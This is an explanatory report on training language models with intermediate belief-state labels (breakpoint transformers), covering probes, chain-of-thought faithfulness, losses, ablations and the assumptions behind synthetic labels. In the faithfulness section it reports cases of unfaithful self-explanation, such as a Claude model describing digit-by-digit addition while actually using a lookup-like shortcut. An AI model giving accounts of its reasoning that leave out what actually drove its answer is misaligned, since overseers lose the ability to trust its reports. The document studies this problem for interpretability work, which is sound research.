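# Training language models on intermediate belief states to make their reasoning inspectable

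## What is a belief state, and why train a model to report one?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers usually train it to answer questions by comparing its final answer with the right one. *Intermediate supervision* adds labels for the steps leading to the answer. In one form, each label gives the truth value of a short statement at a marked place in a text. A person can then ask the trained model which statements hold at any marked place, and compare its reply with the text and with its final answer.

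Research on this form of training relies heavily on very simple stories. *Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs* (Richardson, Tamari and colleagues, 2022) gives this example: John moved to the kitchen. He picked up an apple. John then gave the apple to Mary. A reader who stops after each sentence and assumes that people hand things over in person can fill in the following table.

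| Proposition | After sentence 1 | After sentence 2 | After sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is in the kitchen | true | true | true |
| John has the apple | unknown | true | false |
| Mary has the apple | unknown | false | true |
| Mary is in the kitchen | unknown | unknown | true |

Each row concerns a *proposition*, a short statement that can be true or false. A *belief* is the truth value (true, false or unknown) that a model assigns to a proposition at a point in a text. The beliefs a model reports at one point make up its *belief state*, so each column of the table is a correct belief state. The marked positions, here the ends of the sentences, are *breakpoints*.

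Even this small example requires a choice about labels. Richardson and colleagues mark "John has the apple" false after the first sentence, although no apple has appeared yet and "unknown" seems more natural, because their labels for stories of this kind are only true and false. Their labels for stories about family relations also include "unknown". After "John is the brother of Susan", the proposition "Janice is the mother of John" is unknown, and it becomes true when the reader learns from the next sentence that Janice is Susan's mother.

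The word "belief" implies nothing about consciousness here, and its meaning is weaker than in some other technical uses. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, would call an internal representation belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, is logically coherent, works the same way across subjects, and affects the model's outputs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look only at behaviour. They infer a single number from some of a model's replies about a case, treat it as a degree of belief, and check how well it predicts the model's other replies about the same case. It predicts them well for highly capable models, and they conclude that "belief" is a useful description of such models, whatever the right philosophical account. In this report, a breakpoint model has a belief about the apple as soon as it outputs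 a truth value for the statement about the apple, whether or not anything else in the model uses that value.

### Right answers without the beliefs

In *answer-only training*, the developer labels only the final answer. For the question "Where is the apple?" the label is "kitchen". The model is supposed to infer this from the table, which shows that Mary has the apple, she got it from John, and John was in the kitchen. But the kitchen is also the only place in the story, so a model that always answers with the last place named would be correct without tracking who holds what. Answer-only training would reward it equally.

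Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, measured how well a model can do in this way. They used bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks over stories that a program generates from templates with a vocabulary of 150 words. They kept each story paired with its correct answer, assigned the questions at random, and trained a small neural network on the result. On the second task, which asks where an object is, the network still got 86% right, against 100% with the real questions. On the third task it did better with the random questions than with the real ones (60% against 39%). The experiment shows that a model can score 86% on the second task without the real question, but not whether the network took the same shortcuts when it had the real questions.

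That network was tiny by current standards, but the problem also occurs in much larger models. Tang, Zhao and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) that these models answer questions about the contents of boxes without working out the boxes' state sentence by sentence.

Richardson and colleagues introduced breakpoint modeling, which trains a model on both the table and the answer, at a natural language processing conference in December 2022. They compared it to breakpoints in programming, which are marked lines where a program halts so the programmer can inspect its state.

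In this analogy, the story corresponds to the program, each sentence to a line that may change something, and the belief state to the list of variables that a debugger displays. Richardson and colleagues wanted people to be able to check whether a model's answer agrees with its beliefs, and developers to be able to teach the model which beliefs to have. The analogy is imperfect because a debugger displays the same values that the program will use on its next line, while a breakpoint model computes its belief state with a component added for that purpose. The model's answer may come from some other part of the computation.

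### Why hidden states are hard to read

Developers can inspect every number inside a language model, but it is hard to tell from those numbers what the model believes. Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a long chain of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that in each layer, a mechanism called attention first moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "He" in the apple story can take in information from "John". A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The vectors between the input and the output are the model's *hidden states*, also known as activations, and each may contain thousands of numbers. If the model keeps a record that Mary has the apple, that record is somewhere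 in these hidden states.

Nothing in the model marks where a belief is stored, because training adjusts the model until its outputs are good and never assigns a meaning to any particular number. A single number probably doesn't have a single meaning anyway. According to the theory of superposition, described in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a layer stores more features than it has neurons (the units whose values make up the vector), and one neuron may help to represent dozens or hundreds of features.

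Suppose that a layer has only two numbers and stores three facts, A, B and C, as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When several facts hold, their directions add up. Someone who sees only that the first number is −0.5 cannot tell whether B or C holds. If all three hold, the sum is (0, 0), the same as if none did, so the scheme works only while few facts are active at once. Someone with the list of directions could decode most states, but nobody has that list for a real model, whose vectors are thousands of numbers long. Superposition is still a theory and may be wrong, but activations are hard to understand either way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as difficult to understand even with the specialised tools that the company has built for its own models.

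Question-answering models usually process the story and the question together, so their hidden states for the story already depend on the question. Richardson and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell what a model has taken from the story alone, which is one reason they process the propositions separately.

### A probe, a trained readout, or a written trace

A *readout* is a component that turns a model's internal numbers into a reported belief. Researchers can add one after training by running many texts through the finished model and training a small classifier to predict from the hidden states alone whether, for example, John has the apple. Such a readout is called a *probe*, and it leaves the model unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that this type of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers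 used probes to look for everything from syntactic categories to sentence length. The survey also urges care in interpreting such findings, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. A probe can also find only what training happened to leave in the hidden states, so if answer-only training produced a model that doesn't track who holds the apple, there may be nothing for the probe to find.

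The breakpoint approach trains the readout together with the model, so errors in reported beliefs change the parameters of both. Over many examples, this moves the relevant information to the breakpoints, where the readout can use it. Users can also ask new questions in ordinary language, whereas a probe can typically be used only for the question it was trained on. However, a person or program has to supply truth values for propositions at the breakpoints. Joint training also changes the model being studied, so a good belief state afterward is poor evidence about what the model would have represented without that training.

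The remaining option, which needs no readout, is to read the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. This text is the *trace*, often called a chain of thought. For the apple story, it might be "John is in the kitchen, he has the apple, he gives it to Mary, so the apple is in the kitchen". Anyone can read the trace, and the model's later words can build on it. But it contains only what the model happens to write. If it never mentions where Mary is, the reader has no belief about her location to inspect.

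These methods can describe the same computation quite differently. The forum post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* trained probes to predict the right answer from the hidden states of Google's Gemma-3 27B while the model wrote traces for 500 two-option questions. The traces averaged 260 tokens, and the probes stayed near chance until about the last 40. The experiment does not show whether the model settled on an answer only at the end or had one earlier in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

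### Readable, correct, and relied upon

A reported belief state should be tested for three things, whichever method produced it: whether a person can read it, whether it is correct, meaning that each truth value matches the text at that point, and whether the model's answer depends on it. A belief or step that the answer depends on is called *faithful*.

Readable reports can be incorrect. Anthropic trained a copy of its Claude model to translate hidden states into English. The translations are fluent, but some are false. According to one translation, the text contained a phrase about a white jacket, which it did not. Anyone can catch that type of error by checking the text, but Anthropic notes that similar errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify.

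A readout can be right on one set of statements for the wrong reason. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true. The probes scored over 80% on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had evidently tracked something that coincided with truth in the original data.

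Anyone who wants to understand a model's answer most needs to know whether it depends on the beliefs the model reports, even when those beliefs are correct. A model could report every entry of the apple table correctly and still answer "kitchen" because that is the last place named. Its reported beliefs would then have nothing to do with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a real case of this type, from research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had obtained the result, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the description left out the lookup table.

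Barez and colleagues also suggest checking a written step by replacing it with its logical negation. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant to it. In the apple story, this would mean changing "John is in the kitchen" to false and seeing whether the model still answers "kitchen". A single change can mislead, because the model may have stored the same fact twice, for instance as a separate belief about the apple's location. But if reversing every belief that bears on the answer doesn't change it, the belief state did not produce the answer.

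Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a careful reader could judge from the wording alone, without the intervention, which steps in a mathematical trace matter. They restarted a model many times from each point in a trace and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, the model stopped twice to look for a mistake, using very similar words each time. The first check did not change the probability of its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models judging from the text alone picked out the influential steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best performance possible given the noise in the measurements.

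Dependence does not imply correctness either, because a model can miscalculate, write down the wrong result, and base its answer on it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for the faithfulness of traces, therefore allows a trace with factual errors to be faithful. Accuracy on final answers also cannot replace a test of dependence. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistently clear association between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right across datasets and models.

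A belief state can pass all three tests and still leave something out. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to be complete, meaning it discloses every factor critical to the answer, and a few propositions about John, Mary and an apple may not do that.

Richardson and colleagues (2022) aimed for belief representations that are faithful to the model's final task, and hoped to achieve this by training the knowledge directly into the model's hidden states. But in their discussion of limitations, they concede that it is unclear how the information at the breakpoints causally relates to the model's answers, and that a model may give answers that contradict its own reported beliefs.

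## How does breakpoint training work?

A breakpoint model has one encoder, which turns text into vectors. A small classifier uses these vectors to compute truth values for propositions, and a text generator uses the same vectors to write answers to questions. Training adjusts all three parts together. The generator does not receive the truth values as input, so the model's answers can contradict its beliefs.

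Richardson and colleagues designed the method to work with any text encoder. In their 2022 experiments, they used T5, a transformer from Google with an encoder that converts an input text into one vector per token and a decoder that writes an output text from those vectors. They used a version with 770 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for CLUTRR, a set of program-generated stories about family relations. For bAbI and TRIP, they used a 220-million-parameter version to save computing time. TRIP consists of pairs of short stories written by people, and the model has to find the implausible story in each pair.

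### One vector for each breakpoint

The developer first marks each breakpoint with a special token, written [B]. The apple story then looks like this:

John moved to the kitchen. [B] He picked up an apple. [B] John then gave the apple to Mary. [B]

The token starts with no meaning, so training must fill its vector with whatever the model needs to judge propositions at that point. In the doctoral thesis *What's my model inside of?*, Tamari (2023), one of the method's developers, compares the token to the special token that many earlier models use to collect information about a whole text in a single vector.

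The encoder processes the whole story, including the [B] tokens, in one pass. Attention lets the vector at the second [B] combine "John" from the first sentence with "apple" from the second. The model then computes beliefs from only the vectors at the [B] tokens.

It multiplies each of these vectors by a learned matrix (a linear projection), then divides the result by its length (L2 normalisation). For example, if the result is (3, 4), its length is 5 and it becomes (0.6, 0.8). The normalised vectors all have length 1 and differ only in direction.

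Next, the vectors pass through an added self-attention layer that shares information only among breakpoints. A mask in this layer lets each breakpoint draw on earlier breakpoints but not later ones. The third breakpoint, for instance, can use the second's information that John had the apple. The model then joins the layer's output end to end with its input vector to form the final breakpoint vector, b.

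### Scoring a proposition

The same encoder processes each proposition, such as "John has the apple", separately from the story, with another special token in front of the proposition. The model applies the same kind of projection and normalisation to the output to get a proposition vector, c. Because c doesn't depend on the story, it is the same at every breakpoint.

A *bilinear scorer* combines the two vectors:

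score(b, c) = bᵀ M c + a

Here bᵀ is the breakpoint vector written as a row, M contains learned weights, and a contains learned constants. The scorer produces one score each for true, false and unknown, so M is a stack of three matrices and a holds three numbers. To compute each score, the model multiplies every number in b by every number in c, weights each product by the matching entry in that score's matrix, and adds everything up.

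A toy example with two numbers per vector shows what the matrices do. Let the breakpoint vector b be (0.6, 0.8), let the vector for "John has the apple" be (1, 0), and let the constants be zero. If the matrix for "true" has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 0.5), the vector (1, 0) selects its first column, and the score for "true" is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If the vector for "Mary has the apple" is (0, 1), it selects the second column, and the score is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2. Both scores use the same breakpoint vector but weight its numbers differently.

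The scores can be any numbers, so the model converts them into probabilities with a function called *softmax*. For "true", the formula is:

Pr[true] = exp(s_true) / (exp(s_true) + exp(s_false) + exp(s_unknown))

The three s terms are the scores, and exp(s) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power s. Suppose "John has the apple" scores 2.0 for true, −1.0 for false and 0.5 for unknown. The exponentials are about 7.39, 0.37 and 1.65, which add up to 9.41. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.79, 0.04 and 0.18. The model's belief is the value with the highest probability, in this case "true".

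Richardson and colleagues took this type of scorer from earlier work on probes. Li, Nye and Andreas used one in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) to recover truth values from models they had already trained on the text of simple games. They took the information about an object from the words that mention it, for example by averaging the vectors for "wooden door" wherever the phrase appears. A breakpoint model instead has to gather the information about all objects at the [B] token.

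### The training losses

Training needs a number, the *loss*, that is high when the model's outputs are wrong. For beliefs, the formula is:

L_prop = − Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ log Pr[yᵢⱼₖ]

The label yᵢⱼₖ is the correct truth value of proposition k at breakpoint j in story i, and Pr[yᵢⱼₖ] is the probability the model gives that value. The logarithm is natural, and the sums (Σ) are over all stories, all breakpoints in a story and all propositions at a breakpoint. In the example above, the proposition adds 0.24 to the loss if the correct label is "true" and 3.24 if it is "false".

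Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. If the label is "false", it pushes the score for "false" up and the other two down. The score for "true" gets the larger downward push because the model gave it too much probability. These corrections pass back through the scorer, the added attention layer and the projection, and then into T5.

Richardson and colleagues derive the formula from logic. They treat the labelled data as one long statement that one proposition is true here, *and* another is false there, and so on. They then replace each "and" with a multiplication of probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign makes it a quantity to minimise rather than maximise. The result is cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers.

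The loss treats each proposition separately. If a model marks both "John has the apple" and "Mary has the apple" as true at the same point, the loss goes up for the wrong belief but not for the contradiction. Richardson and colleagues suggest that additional losses based on logical rules could help keep beliefs consistent.

The full loss also covers answers and generated text:

L = λ₁L_prop + λ₂L_qa + λ₃L_gen

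L_qa measures how far the model is from writing the correct answer to a question, and L_gen does the same for two additional writing tasks. Both are cross-entropy losses over the tokens of the correct text. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ determine how much each part counts. Richardson and colleagues tuned them by hand, with λ₁ at 1.0 for all tasks involving only propositions. When they trained beliefs and answers together, they usually left out the proposition loss for the first 5 to 10 passes over the data. For bAbI, they reversed the order to save time, adding question answering to a model already trained on propositions.

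Breakpoint training uses far more labels for beliefs than for answers. The bAbI stories in these experiments have 20 sentences, each followed by a breakpoint with about 10 propositions, so one story has around 200 truth values. The training set of 3,500 stories has about 700,000 truth values, nearly all generated by a program. According to Tamari, the original aim of such dense supervision was to help models handle new combinations of familiar elements. It helped only slightly, but the breakpoints proved useful for understanding how the models behave.

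### Writing events from a single vector

The two writing tasks behind L_gen are meant to make each breakpoint vector hold more information about the nearby text. Richardson and colleagues adapted them from T5's original training, in which the model fills in missing words with access to all the remaining text. In their versions, the decoder works from breakpoint vectors alone.

In *event generation*, the model receives the vector of one breakpoint and has to write out the event just before that breakpoint. From the first [B] in "John went to the store [B] He then picked up the apple [B]", it should produce "John went to the store". This is possible only if the vector has kept who did what and where.

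In *abstraction*, the model averages the vectors of two breakpoints from different stories, and the decoder has to describe what the events have in common. For "John went to the kitchen" and "Mary went to the kitchen", the correct output is "A person went to the kitchen". This should encourage the model to represent similar events in similar ways, whoever takes part. For bAbI and CLUTRR, a program writes the target sentences from the symbolic records behind the stories. TRIP has no such records, so the model instead rewrites a single event with general labels, such as "PER turned off the NOUN" for "John turned off the stove".

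### One reading or twenty

Richardson and colleagues call their design *single-read*, because the encoder processes each story once for all its breakpoints. They compared it with a *multi-pass* model, also built on T5, which encodes the story again for every breakpoint. On each pass, it receives the full story with a # sign marking the breakpoint, as in "John went to the store. # He bought an apple".

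For a story with 20 sentences and 20 breakpoints, the multi-pass model therefore processes 400 sentences, while the single-read model processes only 20. Both models also have to encode the propositions, but these are short. Tamari writes that a breakpoint model can judge hundreds of propositions in a single forward pass, while the alternatives typically handle one breakpoint-proposition pair at a time. Someone who has saved the breakpoint vectors can also check a new proposition at sentence 7 by encoding it and running the scorer, without processing the story again.

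In practice, training time fell by much less than a factor of 20. On bAbI, the breakpoint model took about 34 hours to train on a single graphics processor, while the multi-pass model, which was about equally accurate, took about 63. This is a 46% cut. The paper reports 54%, but that is the new time as a percentage of the old one. The saving was probably limited because both models have to encode the propositions, and the breakpoint model has additional layers and writing tasks to train.

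The drawback of this efficiency is that the encoder processes the story without access to the propositions that will follow. Each breakpoint vector has a fixed size and must contain the information needed for any of them, whereas a model that processes the story and a question together can focus on the information relevant to that question.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the design matter, Richardson and colleagues removed them one by one and retrained the model, a method called *ablation*. The table gives the accuracy of the model's beliefs on development data, which is held out from training and used to compare designs. For CLUTRR it also gives the *contradiction rate* (ρ), the share of stories in which the model's beliefs break at least one logical constraint.

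| Version | CLUTRR accuracy | CLUTRR contradiction rate (ρ) | TRIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 85.5% | 36.7% | 92.8% |
| No self-attention between breakpoints | 77.3% | 54.3% | 89.4% |
| No event generation | 82.1% | 41.8% | 89.4% |
| No abstraction | 82.1% | 42.8% | 92.9% |

On CLUTRR, removing the self-attention layer between breakpoints lowers accuracy by about 8 points and raises the contradiction rate by almost 18 points. Switching to the smaller T5 lowers accuracy less, to 81.8%. One plausible reason the layer matters is that family relations often depend on facts from several sentences, and the layer gives the model another chance to combine them. But removing it also leaves the model with fewer parameters and a shorter breakpoint vector, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from breakpoints no longer exchanging information.

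The writing tasks matter less, each adding a little over 3 points on CLUTRR. On TRIP, event generation adds about the same amount, while abstraction makes no real difference. The full models' results are the best of several runs, so differences of a fraction of a point mean little.

The ablations also show that processing the story once does not alone make the beliefs more accurate. The multi-pass model averaged 81.4% on the CLUTRR development data. The breakpoint model does worse than that without the added attention layer, and less than a point better if either writing task is removed.

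### Beliefs informed by later text

A belief "at sentence 1" may depend on sentence 3, so it isn't necessarily what the model had concluded by the end of sentence 1. T5's encoder is *bidirectional*, which means each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The vector at the first [B] can therefore contain information from the rest of the story.

The mask described earlier does not prevent this, because it applies only to the added self-attention layer between breakpoints. The vectors pass through the unmasked encoder before they reach that layer, and the model also joins these vectors to the layer's output. In the debugger analogy, a programmer who stops at line 1 might find values that already depend on line 3.

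Richardson and colleagues left the encoder unmasked because later text is sometimes needed to establish what was true earlier. Their example is "John has the apple. He then moved to the kitchen." The second sentence implies that "John is in the kitchen" was false after the first, because John must have moved there from somewhere else. They added the mask to limit, but not eliminate, the influence of later text on part of the breakpoint vector.

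The right label in the example depends on how much of the story it takes into account. A reader who has stopped after the first sentence would label John's location "unknown", while someone who knows the whole story would label it "not in the kitchen". Both labels are reasonable, but only the first fits the idea of following a model's beliefs as a story unfolds.

The TRIP labels use the past tense for what must have been true before an event, and attach that statement to the breakpoint after the event. After "John closed the oven", for example, "oven was open" is true and "oven is open" is false. In the same way, "John was in the kitchen" could be labeled false at the second breakpoint, so the model would not need to look ahead.

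The CLUTRR labels reflect what a reader would know after stopping at the breakpoint. The label for "Janice is the mother of John" stays "unknown" until the sentence that settles it, so a model that reports the relation too early gets a higher loss. But the model can still use later text to arrive at the right label. It might learn to answer "unknown" whenever the decisive sentence comes after the breakpoint. Its belief would then be correct, but it wouldn't show what the model could work out from the text before the breakpoint alone.

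Experiments with another bidirectional model suggest that later words can change a vector considerably. In *When Only Time Will Tell*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) reran such models from the beginning each time they added a word to a sentence. They used cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles, to measure how far the vector for an earlier word moved in BERT, an older model from Google. The next word moved the vector by 0.34 to 0.39 on average, even in sentences that require no major reinterpretation. In the longer sentences, the seventh word after it moved the vector by only 0.02 to 0.03. These figures are for ordinary words, not for [B] tokens in T5, and a vector can move without changing any belief that the model outputs.

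To test directly whether a belief depends on later text, one could run the trained model on the full apple story, record its probabilities at the first breakpoint, then delete everything after that breakpoint and run the model again. If the probabilities for a proposition differ, the deleted text affected the belief. Repeating this at every breakpoint would give the share of beliefs that depend on later text. Richardson and colleagues do not report such a test, and their multi-pass model is not a substitute because it also receives the full story each time.

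*Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which bidirectional models with standard training labeled longer and longer beginnings of a text.

Such a test could mislead if the shortened stories are unlike anything in the training data. The bAbI stories for the breakpoint models all have 20 sentences, so a model might change its beliefs about a one-sentence story just because the input is unfamiliar. The tester could check this by replacing the later sentences instead of deleting them. If "John then gave the apple to Mary" becomes "John then went to the garden", the story is as long as before, and no belief about the first two sentences should change.

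Other designs keep later text out from the start. Li and colleagues gave their encoder only the text up to the point in question. A bidirectional encoder has to be run again for each point. For a 20-sentence story, the model would process 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 sentences, which loses most of the advantage of the single-read design.

A *causal* model, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, avoids this extra computation because it computes the vector at each [B] only once. But as Madureira and colleagues point out, a causal model also cannot revise a vector when later words show that its first interpretation was wrong. For instance, if the word after "This is the honey" is "bee", the model cannot revise its vector for "honey". It could still report at a later breakpoint that John had not been in the kitchen earlier, but it could not correct its belief at the first breakpoint.

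*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) describes a related form of training. Its models keep a compact memory, which they update as they process a long series of events in a simulated world. At chosen points, training continues on a temporary branch with a question about the current state of the world, such as where an object is. The branch contains only the question and the events so far, so the model cannot use later text to answer. Training uses both the loss on the answer and the usual loss for predicting the next token. The branch is then discarded, so neither the question nor the answer affects the rest of the story.

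On a test that hides bAbI questions in longer texts, this raised one model's accuracy to 31.1%, from 25.6% with training on the events alone. Kim and Kothari do not establish how much of the gain came from the long delay before each question and how much from general practice at answering questions. Their model answers in ordinary text rather than through a separate readout, so each question needs its own branch, whereas a breakpoint model can check hundreds of propositions against vectors it has already computed.

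## Who writes the intermediate labels, and what do they assume?

People write very few of the labels that breakpoint training needs. In *Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs*, Richardson and colleagues used programs to label CLUTRR and bAbI, and used existing human annotations for TRIP. Labels produced by a program, a set of rules or another model are called *synthetic annotations*. They take little work to produce, but the rules behind them hold in a small invented world and often fail in ordinary prose. A model trained on these labels learns the rules too, because any other answer raises the loss.

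### Family stories and beliefs that never change

The program behind *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) works out the answer before it writes the story. It builds a random family tree that obeys a set of kinship rules, picks one relation to ask about, and works backwards to simpler facts that prove it. It then turns those facts into text using sentences that crowd workers wrote for chains of one to three facts, which it joins to cover longer chains.

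*Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022) prints a record with two sentences. In the first, Dorothy goes out for ice cream with her brother Michael. In the second, Michael is the proud father of Donald. The question is how Dorothy is related to Donald, and the proof has one step: Donald's father is Michael and Michael's sister is Dorothy, so Dorothy is Donald's aunt.

To get labels from such proofs, Richardson and colleagues attach each stated or proved fact to the breakpoint where it first holds. They add more propositions using rules about inverse relations (if Michael is Dorothy's brother, she is his sister) and exclusive ones (nobody is both grandfather and grandmother of the same person). They label anything that does not follow from the text as unknown. Once a belief becomes true or false, it can never change, a rule they call monotonicity. This gives the following labels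 for Dorothy's family.

| Proposition | After sentence 1 | After sentence 2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael is the brother of Dorothy | true | true | stated, then monotonicity |
| Dorothy is the sister of Michael | true | true | inverse relation |
| Dorothy is the aunt of Donald | unknown | true | proof |
| Dorothy is the uncle of Donald | unknown | false | excluded by "aunt" |

These labels change many beliefs from unknown to true or false, but they never require the model to revise a belief that is already true or false. For example, a passage might read, "Clara's father Peter taught her to sail. Years later, a blood test showed that he was her uncle." Under the CLUTRR rules, "Peter is the father of Clara" becomes true after the first sentence and has to stay true. If the rules also treat "father" and "uncle" as exclusive, "Peter is the uncle of Clara" is labeled false at the end,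 even though the passage establishes it. The rules have the same problem with facts that really change, such as who is married to whom.

The kinship rules are also too simple for real families. In the earlier example, the program infers that Janice is John's mother because she is the mother of his sister Susan. It would infer the same from "John's sister Susan is the daughter of Janice, their father's second wife", though most readers would assume John has a different mother. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they oversimplified kinship and gender roles to keep the data manageable.

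Sometimes the rules conflict even within the benchmark. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (November 2026) tested a system on 1,048 CLUTRR stories in symbolic form and reports that it got all but nine right. In those nine, the benchmark's own rules derive two different relations. This can happen because a grandmother's son, for example, may be one's father or uncle. If the program marks one relation true and the other false, the model is penalised for a conclusion that follows equally well from the story.

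Turning facts into prose can also introduce errors. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning from Text*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) had GPT-3 translate each story into logical facts and used a logic solver for the reasoning, so they could trace a wrong answer to its source. They found many errors in the original CLUTRR data that are hard to detect by hand. On the template-based bAbI stories, their system's answers differed from only two labels, and both questions were ambiguous. Richardson and colleagues generated their CLUTRR stories from scratch, so their data may not contain the same errors.

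### Simulated rooms where nothing happens unseen

The bAbI labels come from a simulator, which records where everyone is and who holds what. Richardson and colleagues turn this record into propositions and add more using three kinds of rule: an object can be in only one place and have only one holder; some events are opposites, such as picking up a ball and dropping it; and an object that nobody moves stays where it is and keeps the same holder.

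The last four sentences of one of their training stories are in the table below, with the labels that these rules imply.

| Sentence | Bill has the milk | Fred has the milk | The milk is in the cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill took the milk. | true | false | no suitable label |
| Fred discarded the football. | true | false | no suitable label |
| Bill travelled to the cinema. | true | false | true |
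| Bill left the milk. | false | false | true |

The second sentence mentions neither Bill nor the milk, so "Bill has the milk" remains true only under the rule that things stay put. The third sentence moves the milk without mentioning it. In the first two rows, a reader who had only these four sentences would not know where the milk is. But the program can only use "true" and "false", so it must either mark the proposition false or leave it out.

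Each of these labels slightly lowers the model's score for "unknown", so a model trained only on bAbI learns never to give that answer. After "Someone had taken the letter before Ruth arrived", it would have to answer yes or no when asked whether Ruth's brother has the letter, although the sentence doesn't indicate which is correct.

The rule that things stay put is an old one in AI, often called the law of inertia. Yang and colleagues include it in their logic program, where it amounts to this:

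F holds at time t + 1 if F holds at time t and no known event ends F.

The solver treats the lack of any recorded event as proof that nothing happened. That is safe in a simulator, which records everything, but writers leave most events out. For example, suppose a story says, "On Monday, Tom left his bicycle unlocked outside the station. On Friday, he walked to work." Many readers will suspect that someone stole the bicycle, but the solver will label "The bicycle is outside the station" as still true on Friday.

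The rule that an object is in only one place fails on "The keys are in the drawer in the kitchen", because the keys are in both the drawer and the kitchen, and the rule that an object has only one holder fails on "Ruth and Sam own the boat together".

Tamari worked on the simulator as part of a thesis on how the environments that supply text and labels shape language models. The thesis adapts a line from Wittgenstein: "The limits of my environments mean the limits of my language (models)".

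### Stories that people wrote and labelled

TRIP has the most human input of the three datasets. In *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (2021), Storks, Gao and colleagues asked crowd workers to write short stories about everyday household actions. Other workers then replaced one sentence in each story to make it physically implausible. The dataset has 675 plausible and 1,472 implausible stories.

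In one implausible story, Ann unplugs the telephone in the second sentence and hears it ring in the fifth. According to the labels, unplugging changes "powered" from true to false, and ringing requires "powered" to be true. These labels contradict each other intentionally, because the model is supposed to find the conflict.

The two sentences conflict only if nobody plugged the telephone back in between them. A novelist could write "Ann unplugged the telephone and went to bed. Its ringing woke her at seven", and readers would assume that someone else had reconnected it, or wonder who had. So TRIP also trains models to assume that the text mentions every event that matters, even though people wrote it.

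The labels cover 20 attributes, such as whether an object is open, hot, wet or in pieces. Storks and colleagues chose them partly by looking at the conflicts in a sample of the stories. A state outside this list gets no label. After "Tom locked the door", for example, the door is labelled as not open, just as it would be if Tom had only closed it.

People also disagree, even about simple sentences. When Storks and colleagues had two people label 157 sentences, the labelers' agreement was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Only the training labels were written entirely by hand. For the validation and test stories, classifiers trained on those labels proposed values and a person revised them. This saves time, but a reviser may accept a plausible wrong label that they would not have written themselves.

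### Labels that a model can guess

When a program writes both the stories and the labels, it can leave patterns in the data that let a model find the right label without following the story. For example, CLUTRR uses gendered first names. Richardson and colleagues include "Lisa is the father of Derrick" among their example propositions, and a model can mark it false from the name "Lisa" alone.

To check for this, they trained a version of T5 on the propositions alone, without the stories. It always did worse than their weakest model with access to the stories, a BiLSTM (an older type of neural network). They give no figures, and the test was easy to pass. The BiLSTM was right on about 59% of the CLUTRR propositions and 80% of the bAbI ones, while always choosing the most common label would be right on 42% and 66%. A model without the stories could therefore have beaten the most common label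 by more than ten points on either dataset and still have done worse than the BiLSTM.

A second risk is that the same piece of proof appears in both the training and the test stories, so a model can recall it instead of working it out. This is likely if there are few names. Ignoring gender, 20 names can fill the three roles in a proof like Dorothy's in only 6,840 ways, while the 300 names in the original CLUTRR can fill them in almost 27 million. Richardson and colleagues added more names to the training stories and replaced some names with abstract placeholders. This makes it harder to memorise particular people, but it doesn't address regularities in the order of sentences or in which propositions the program selects for questions.

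All the inference rules for CLUTRR were checked by hand. A reviewer can catch a wrong rule this way, such as one that calls a brother's son a cousin, but will find it much harder to notice a rule that is right for every story the program can generate and wrong for a family with half-siblings.

TRIP required writers to make each replacement sentence plausible on its own. This rules out sentences like "Tom ate the spoon," which a model could recognize as implausible without the rest of the story.

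### Labels from a teacher model

Rules can supply the labels only in a domain small enough for someone to write the rules down. For law or medicine, researchers can instead ask a stronger model to reason through each training question and take the labels from its reasoning. Wang, Fan and colleagues published a method of this type in *DAIS* (July 2026). Its labels are short answers to sub-questions rather than truth values for propositions.

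A DeepSeek model first writes a trace for each training question. A second DeepSeek model keeps the trace only if its final answer is correct and the input or earlier steps support each step. If the trace fails, the second model tries up to twice to write a better one, and the question is dropped if neither attempt passes. The second model then breaks the trace into two to five sub-questions with answers. Each later sub-question comes with the answers to earlier ones, so the smaller model being trained learns to build on them. At test time, it receives only the original question.

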